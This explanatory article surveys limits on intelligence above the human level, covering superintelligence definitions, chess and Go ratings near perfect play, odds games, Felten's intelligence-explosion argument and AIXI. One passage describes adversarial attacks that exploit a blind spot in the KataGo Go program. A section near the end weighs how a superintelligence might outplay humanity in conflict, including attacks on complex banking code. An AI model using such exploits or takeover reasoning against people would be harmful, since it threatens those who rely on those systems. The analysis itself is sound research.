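# Upper limits on intelligence and capability beyond the human level

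## What a ceiling on intelligence means

The upper limits of intelligence are the bounds on how well any thinking system, living or artificial, could perform. They have become a practical matter because AI already does better than people at many tasks, which raises the question of how much further ability could go and what would stop it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 AI systems had proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The same systems still had trouble learning continually, working through very long inputs and planning reliably.

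There is no agreed definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) opens with the admission that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". A rough definition is enough for questions about limits. Intelligence here means the ability to do well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as predicting, planning, proving theorems and persuading people. It does not include strength, dexterity or consciousness.

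IQ is of little use far above the human range. An IQ score ranks a person within a group. The average is set at 100, and on the usual American scale one standard deviation is 15 points. Roughly one person in 77 billion would score 200 or higher, and that is several times the number of people alive, so a score of 2,000 has no meaning. Legg and Hutter argue more generally that a relative scale stops working when some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Their absolute measure adds up performance over every task that a computer could pose. By definition, the highest score goes to AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent. For agents short of that ideal, it is easier to consider one task at a time.

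### Ceilings and headroom

A task's ceiling is the best performance any system could reach, given stated resources and information. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

A ceiling on intelligence depends heavily on the resources and information available. A doctor who has only a patient's description of a pain has a lower ceiling on diagnostic accuracy than one who also has a scan. A brilliant doctor without the scan may do worse than an ordinary doctor with it. Stating the resources also makes room for the rival view of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On that view, the question is how well any learner could do after a fixed amount of experience, such as a year.

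*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes two reasons why there may be little headroom above human performance. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult never loses, and no machine can improve on that. Other tasks are so hard that the ceiling itself is low. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead with any skill, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, a vastly better mind would hardly do so either. A human and a machine would tie in both cases, but both weather forecasts would be bad, and improving them, if possible, would depend more on better measurements than on better thinking.

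Whether headroom counts as small also depends on the units. Suppose a clerk copies 99 figures out of 100 correctly. The clerk is only one percentage point below the ceiling, but averages 100 figures per error, while a perfect machine could copy infinitely many without one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a similar example to warn against reading too much into a capability curve that shoots upwards, because the same system can go to infinity on one scale and only reach 100% on another. A 1% error rate hardly matters for a shopping list, but it would almost certainly make the result wrong in a calculation of ten thousand steps that must all be right. Even "easy" tasks can therefore have headroom that matters once people string them together.

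Heninger and Johnson give three reasons why many people assume there is ample room to improve on human performance at nearly every task. The hardest to dismiss is that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans happened to be close to the maximum, though this argument concerns the human brain as a whole and leaves open whether any particular task has a low ceiling. The second is that machines have already surpassed people at some tasks, which is direct evidence of room for improvement at those tasks but only a hint about the rest. The third is the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. Such an intellect would have perfect information as well as perfect reasoning, and no real system has perfect information.

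### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

"Far outperforms" is imprecise, and *From AGI to ASI*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and have since revised, sets a more specific threshold than most definitions do. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. They use "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. With 20,000 experts, that means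 matching 200,000 person-years of skilled work within a year, on virtually any problem.

The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, a group with better tools and enough time could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem, so no system could ever count as exceeding human ability. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, on which a system counts as superintelligent only if a large group of humans working alongside it would add nothing. They set that test aside, partly because it suggests that people would become obsolete, when it would still take people to put the system to uses they find worthwhile.

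A system could clear such a bar in more than one way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A falling teacup would seem to take hours to land, though from table height it would be closer to one hour. Such a mind would still have to wait for physical events. If it needed the result of a laboratory culture that takes a week to grow, the wait would seem to last about 190 years, and thinking faster would only make it seem longer.

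Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. Large companies are a weak version of it, though Bostrom reserves the term for something far more powerful than any existing organisation. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, because the job splits into thousands of pieces that a person can handle, but it cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires. Coordination is the limiting factor, because somebody has to divide the task and the parts have to communicate. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. And if a tenth of a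 job has to be done in sequence, extra workers cannot make the whole job more than ten times faster.

Quality superintelligence thinks better at equal speed and size. Bostrom's book draws a comparison with animals, in which a chimpanzee given ten thousand times as long to think would still not do algebra. AISafety.info uses the example of general relativity, which Einstein discovered but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Nobody can run that experiment, so the claim rests on intuition, though a widely shared one. Better thinking is still limited by the available evidence and concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could derive general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on,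 and any new theory it did produce would still need to be tested against the physical world.

Bostrom argued that the three forms differ less in the long run than they do at first. Each is suited to different tasks, but each could in time build the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra centuries of thinking to design a better one. If that is right, a limit that stops one form would only delay progress. The argument assumes, however, that enough ordinary thinking can reveal how to build better minds.

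The same assumption matters for how soon anything could reach the Google DeepMind bar. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count, since anyone with enough computers could run millions of copies of a single human-level system. They leave open which problems such a group could solve. Having many copies may be enough for a problem that splits into parts, but a million minds of median ability might get no further than one on a problem like discovering relativity.

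### Absolute and practical limits

An absolute limit applies to every system, whatever its design and budget, while a practical limit applies only to the systems of a particular time and would rise with more money, time, data or ingenuity. People who disagree about how far AI can go are often talking about different kinds of limit.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, lists the points at which AI progress might stop, ordered roughly from absolute limits to practical ones. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game whose rules favour the other side. With perfect hardware and software, it would still have finite matter and energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips may stop improving far short of what physics allows, and neural networks, the type of program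 behind current AI, may use computing power much less efficiently than some undiscovered method. Training data may lack whole areas of skill, especially knowledge that people have never put into words. Progress may also stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI systems that started it. Ord objects that discussions of runaway AI progress sometimes assume it would halt only at the first limit on this list, and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing.

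Practical limits can move quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in what they call effective compute. This doesn't necessarily bring a tenfold increase in ability, and it doesn't shorten experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

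Past progress is weak evidence of where the ceiling lies, as a standard equation for growth towards a limit shows. Let A be a measure of ability and K its ceiling. In the simplest such model, which Ord also uses, ability grows each year by a proportion k(1 − A/K), where k is the growth rate with no ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth runs at 99% of that rate, and no realistic measurement would detect the difference. The rate falls by half only when A reaches half of K. Real progress need not follow this curve, but in general a steep trend is compatible with a ceiling just ahead and with one a thousand times higher.

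What a ceiling means also depends on what more intelligence would achieve. Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes to treat intelligence as one input among several and to ask which of the others becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. His essay is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). The two positions are compatible, because brain power may be the bottleneck today and stop being one well before any mind reaches its ceiling.

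Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits on a superintelligence in a table, sorted into six groups. The version below adds a last column on what might ease each limit.

| Limit | What it rules out or slows down | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light; unlimited calculation or storage from finite matter and energy | Nothing known, though present computers may be far from the bound |
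| Real time | Results from an experiment before the physical process has run its course | Accurate simulation, where one is possible |
| Physical manipulation | Certain arrangements of matter; instant construction | More energy and better factories, for construction only |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control of things that nobody has measured precisely enough | More observations and better instruments, up to a point |
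| Computational complexity | Exact answers to the hardest cases of some problems | Approximate answers, which are often good enough |
| Logic | A single method that answers every question of certain kinds | Separate proofs for individual questions |

These limits show that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but they are much less help with the questions people usually ask. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

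Most of the theorems concern perfect performance. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, yet programs play superb chess without such a search. Ruling out a concrete feat would require a proof that the problem is hard and that no good approximation exists, and theorists have far fewer results of that kind. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn how good approximations can get is to find them and run them. Whether a superintelligence could cure ageing therefore depends mostly on cells, drugs and the length of clinical trials, and very little on the speed of light or Gödel's theorem.

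## Chess and Go: how far above humans the best play lies

Board games without dice or hidden cards have an exact upper limit on how well they can be played, even when nobody knows where it is. Every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, provided neither side makes a mistake from then on. A perfect player never turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss. Decades of chess and Go records give some idea of how close people and machines have come to this limit.

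### Solved games

Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. *Othello is Solved* (2023) distinguishes three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves that result but need not show how to play. A weak solution adds a practical strategy that secures the result for each side from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result for every possible position, including those that only bad play would reach.

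In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers, proving that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until they reached those positions. The search had to examine only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers, because proving that a player can get at least a draw requires just one good reply to each opposing move.

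*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives checkers as an example of a problem that allows no further improvement once it is completely solved. The best human player had not been far below perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the dominant player of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of serious games in four decades.

*Othello is Solved* announced a weak solution of Othello, which has about 10^28 positions and is also a draw with perfect play. Connect Four has been known to be a win for the first player since 1988, and in 2025 Markus Böck strongly solved it on consumer-grade hardware. Chess has around 10^44 legal positions and Go around 10^170. Nobody has solved either game, so the distance to perfect play can only be estimated.

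### The Elo scale and the best chess players

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict the average score per game when a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91, which is about 91 points from 100 games. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the ratings of two groups that never play each other may not be comparable.

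According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Chess programs, called engines, are rated on separate lists. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3804 at fast time limits. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) lists the same engine at 3829 in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. These ratings differ by nearly 300 points because the games and opponents differ.

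Taken at face value, a 1,000-point rating gap between Carlsen and Stockfish 18 gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.003 per game, or one draw in about 160 games. The exact figure is unreliable because top players hardly ever play engines on equal terms, but the gap is clearly huge. It is still growing. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19 over Stockfish 18.

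### Why perfect chess is hard to rate

Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Elo ratings cannot always distinguish perfect players from imperfect ones. A player whose mistakes were never serious enough to lose would draw every game against a perfect player and get the same rating.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, already looks much like this. In *Chess is a Draw*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, one player described a master-level tournament in which two thirds of the games had finished, all as draws.

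Engine tournaments avoid the problem by starting from lopsided positions. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of the main engine championship since 2014. In the final that ended in February 2019, 81 of 100 games were draws. In the 2026 final, which Stockfish won 59 to 41 against the newcomer Reckless, only 36 were. The engines had become much stronger in between, which should have produced more draws, but the organisers now choose openings in which one side is close to winning. Each engine plays each opening from both sides. Chessdom noted in an earlier report that risky openings are necessary to get decisive games at this level. The measured gap between two engines therefore depends partly on the choice of openings, and Stockfish's lead of about 63 Elo points would probably be smaller from ordinary ones.

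In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimated the rating of perfect chess. Regan compared players' moves with an engine's choices and fitted a straight line relating the players' ratings to their average error. The line reaches zero error at 3571. Regan also checked this figure with a simple calculation. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, the player's expected score is 0.01, which by the Elo formula means a gap of 798 points. Perfect play would then be rated just under 3600, a figure that engines have since passed on their own rating lists.

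Regan's later seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), apply the same reasoning to engines. He considers it plausible that the best engines, given plenty of time and a little randomness in their moves, could score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no opponent could be rated more than about 190 points above them, which puts the ceiling in the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range. His own measurements cannot determine the ceiling, because the engine analysis behind them is only about as strong as a player rated 3100 to 3200.

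Newer engines may have gained some of those 190 points since Regan wrote about Stockfish 17. Stockfish 18 gained 28 points over version 17.1 on the fast list, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, although gains measured from lopsided openings may exaggerate the progress. Other methods give far higher ceilings. Extending the trend in draw rates until every game is a draw gives about 5,200, and extending the trend in search depth to the length of a whole game gives about 6,900. Both estimates assume that the trends stay linear well beyond the data.

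Perfect chess also has no single rating. In a drawn position, a perfect player may choose any move that keeps the draw, including moves that give the opponent an easy game. A player who picked among these moves at random would never lose, but might win few games against Stockfish. Another perfect player who knew Stockfish's weaknesses and steered towards them would win more, so their ratings could be far apart.

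### Go and the flaws of superhuman programs

Go players can also measure the skill gap between two people by how many extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start for an even game.

Computers overtook professionals at Go within about a year. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. A later version won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals around the start of 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, and its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that version.

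The margin looks much smaller when measured in handicap stones than in rating points. According to Go folklore, a perfect player could give a top professional about three stones, or four if the professional's life were at stake. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and won. Lee Sedol played two games with a two-stone handicap against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019 and won one of them. These few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that two stones made for a fairly even contest at the time. If the folklore is roughly right, professionals were only a few stones from perfect play, even though they trailed the programs by well over 1,000 rating points and had almost no chance in an even game. A small, steady advantage is enough to win nearly every game between players who make few mistakes.

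Superhuman programs can still be a long way from perfect. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by letting KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo rated such groups as safe until it was too late to save them. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough that human amateurs could beat it.

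People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. In a 2024 follow-up study, members of the same group tested three defences, including training on such attacks, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

KataGo's high rating came from games against opponents that did not know about the weakness. A perfect player would have no such weakness, so a program that loses to an amateur in this way must be well below perfect play. The result also casts some doubt on Regan's 25% assumption, because ordinary engine tournaments would not reveal a comparable flaw in a chess engine. But nobody has published an attack of this kind that works nearly as well against Stockfish.

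### Computing power and Felten's argument

Engines get stronger at a fairly steady rate with each doubling of computing. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira had the chess engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at search depths from 6 to 20 half-moves. Each extra half-move added about 66 Elo points. A modern engine needs very roughly twice as much computing to search one half-move deeper, so a tenfold increase in computing would add about 220 points.

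Such a trend has to stop at perfect play, and researchers have observed this in small games. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex on boards small enough for perfect play to be known. Their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off at perfect play. Full-size chess shows no clear sign of levelling off yet. In the experiment reported in Rebel's *Time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 played copies of itself that had 2 to 16 times as much thinking time. The author reasoned that a nearly perfect engine would gain nothing from the extra time, and concluded from the results that the limit was still far off. He recalled that in the 1990s some people had expected every game to be a draw once engines searched 14 half-moves ahead.

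In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the history of chess engines to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an ever faster pace. Writing on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, he noted that engine ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He suggested that designing machines might be similar, so that exponentially better designers make only steady progress.

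Felten expressed this as an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A thousandfold rise in intelligence, from 10 units to 10,000, would make further progress only four times as fast. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design works like chess, but he found it very plausible that it does, and he thought that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why it doesn't.

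The weak point is the unit, Elo, which Felten calls the natural measure of chess skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic by definition. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds (points scored for each point conceded) by ten, so when ratings rise in a straight line, odds grow exponentially.

The choice between ratings and odds matters greatly for self-improvement. If the speed of self-improvement is proportional to the odds instead of the rating, then at 220 points per tenfold increase in the input, the odds grow as the input to the power 220/400, or 0.55. Intelligence then grows roughly like T^2.2, much faster than Felten's result but without an explosion. At the 500 points per tenfold that Jones found in Hex, the power is 1.25, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time under the same equation. Real growth would stop somewhere, and odds of winning are no better than rating points as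 a measure of engineering value. But the same kind of data from games can support slow growth or an explosion, depending on how design skill turns into better machines, which ratings don't measure.

Another difficulty is that Felten counts algorithms as an input alongside hardware, but in self-improvement the machines would be producing better algorithms. According to the Stockfish developers, upgrading from version 14 to version 17 let users analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. The releases were about three years apart, so the software's efficiency grew by roughly 75% a year. By this measure, the output of the design work grew exponentially. The developers also had increasing computing power for training and tests, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better ideas.

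Even where returns diminish, there need not be a ceiling. Yampolskiy's example is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit although each term is smaller than the last. It grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so a process like this could look much like a plateau to anyone waiting for results.

### Playing without a piece

Ratings show how often a stronger player wins from an equal start. Odds games, in which the stronger side begins without one or more pieces, show how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. Versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero trained for odds games have played over a million of them against people online. The project's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report on several matches.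 The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, describes others (Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
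| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
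| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute) | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight challenge, which had a $300 prize. Several other grandmasters tried at the same time limit and did not come close to an even score.

People do much better against Leela when they have hours to think, because they avoid many of the mistakes it relies on. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, although it moved at blitz speed in both. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. By the Elo formula, Carlsen, rated 2804, could then expect to score about 76% with the extra knight.

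A player who starts a piece down can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, a player missing a rook would lose every time, however intelligent. Strong play in odds games therefore differs from strong play in ordinary ones. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the side with the handicap often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. In Jerusalem, the people who won simplified the game into endings where little could go wrong. They had to be very precise. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97% on the website's measure, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

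### Chance and hidden cards

Luck and hidden information also limit what skill can achieve. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from their program. The limit of skill in this game is therefore known almost exactly, but a player who reaches it still cannot see the opponent's cards and will lose many hands.

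In the more complicated no-limit game, the program Libratus beat four leading professionals in 2017 by an average of about 0.15 big blinds per hand, though either side could lose up to 200 in a single hand. The match ran to 120,000 hands so that luck would average out, whereas a handful of chess games is enough to show that Stockfish is better than Carlsen. A far more skilful player could easily lose a contest that is more like a single hand of poker.

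### From board games to open conflict

Superior skill could count for less in wars, elections and business rivalries than it does in chess. This matters because some arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a superintelligence would outplay humanity much as Stockfish outplays a grandmaster. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in its first three days of training, under exactly the rules it would face later. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of a war, and real attempts are slow and expensive. The two sides may also start with resources far more unequal than in a chess game where one player gives up a rook. A human in an odds match isn't allowed to consult Stockfish, but an army or a company can use AI systems of its own, find allies or refuse to fight.

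Other differences could make skill count for more in the real world than in chess. The rules of chess protect the weaker player, because even a brilliant opponent cannot invent a new piece, take control of the other side's pieces or tamper with the clock, and all its moves are visible. Outside games there are options that nobody has thought of yet, and a better mind may find them first.

The odds games suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether the side with more resources can simplify. A player who is a rook up can trade pieces until little can go wrong. A bank that could run on a few thousand lines of thoroughly checked code would have a similar defence against a cleverer attacker. But most banks depend on millions of lines that no one person understands, which is more like the complicated positions in which Leela usually wins despite starting with fewer pieces.

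## AIXI: whether intelligence is one quantity with a maximum

A chess rating measures skill at one game. Comparing the general intelligence of two minds requires combining their results at chess, medicine, translation and everything else, and deciding how much each task counts. The most ambitious attempt to do this is the Legg-Hutter score, which covers every task that a computer could pose. The score has a maximum, so if it measures intelligence correctly, intelligence has a maximum too.

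### The Legg-Hutter score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. To keep total reward finite, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.

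An agent's score is then

score = sum over all computable environments m of 2^(−K(m)) × V(m),

where V(m) is the total reward the agent can expect in m. K(m), the Kolmogorov complexity of m, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces m. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

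Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, so some must have more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

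The score rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score lower than a crude program that records which actions have led to reward, because the crude program learns a little in a huge number of environments and Deep Blue does nothing useful outside chess. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score, but they suspect the result might be unimpressive compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

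Complex tasks hardly affect the total score. If the shortest program that specifies the chess environment were 1,000 bits long, going from hopeless to perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301).

### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same weights as the score. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the rest. Its forecast is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by probability. Ray Solomonoff devised this method of prediction in the 1960s, and the number of errors it makes has a mathematical bound.

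AIXI chooses each action by considering every possible course of future actions and observations and taking the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate drive to explore. It tries something new whenever the information is likely to be worth more than the reward it gives up, and stops exploring when nothing useful is left to learn.

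AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent can expect more reward across all computable environments with these weights, but an agent that does worse on average may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player earns a note for each "yes" until the 13th round, when the questioner shoots any player who says "yes". Any sensible player will be saying "yes" every time by then, but a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive.

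No computer can run AIXI. Calculating K(m) means finding the shortest program that produces m, and ruling out a shorter one requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Even if K were known, planning would be infeasible, because with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 10^30 courses of events over 50 steps.

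Programs can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing power. However, according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. They also point out that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only computable worlds and AIXI is uncomputable. Researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

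### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a "reference machine", in effect a choice of programming language. Suppose there are only three tasks, and their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
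|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Task 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875, and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875. On the second machine, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.7375. The same two agents are therefore equally intelligent by one measure and far apart by the other.

The usual defence is that any reference machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most that program's length. Such a constant is harmless for many purposes, but here a difference of two bits is enough to separate two tied agents, and a 100-bit translation program could allow a weight to change by a factor of 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect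 to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter when nothing restricts it. The paper starts with an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, and builds a reference machine that gives a high weight to an environment in which the first departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that the penalty doesn't exist, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when an ordinary reference machine is used to measure it, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to favor it.

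These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Checking whether programs translate between the suspect machine and a trusted one with few extra bits doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the trusted machine, and rigged machines can do quite well on the test. For example, a machine that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward can run ordinary programs with only about ten extra bits.

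Other critics object to the foundations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that software has no performance of its own, because its behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett derives a different upper bound, for a learner that always adopts the least specific rule that fits its examples. That bound assumes that all tasks within a given physical system are equally likely, so it too depends on a choice of weights.

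### The case against a single scale

Learning gives no advantage on average if all tasks get equal weight, even though that weighting may seem neutral. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known "no-free-lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a certain kind. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples.

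Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. Each three-digit opening can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any prediction rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences. A program that predicts 0 after 000 does no better across all 16 than one that predicts 1.

Real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Nearly all long sequences are patternless, but the ones people care about, such as tides, sentences and heartbeats, are full of regularities. A learner that looks for patterns therefore has an advantage in practice. The theorems still matter because they show that an agent can be better than average only relative to some assumption about which tasks it will meet, such as the Legg-Hutter weights. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the score could instead concentrate on tasks that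 interest people now or in the future, though excluding all other tasks entirely would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

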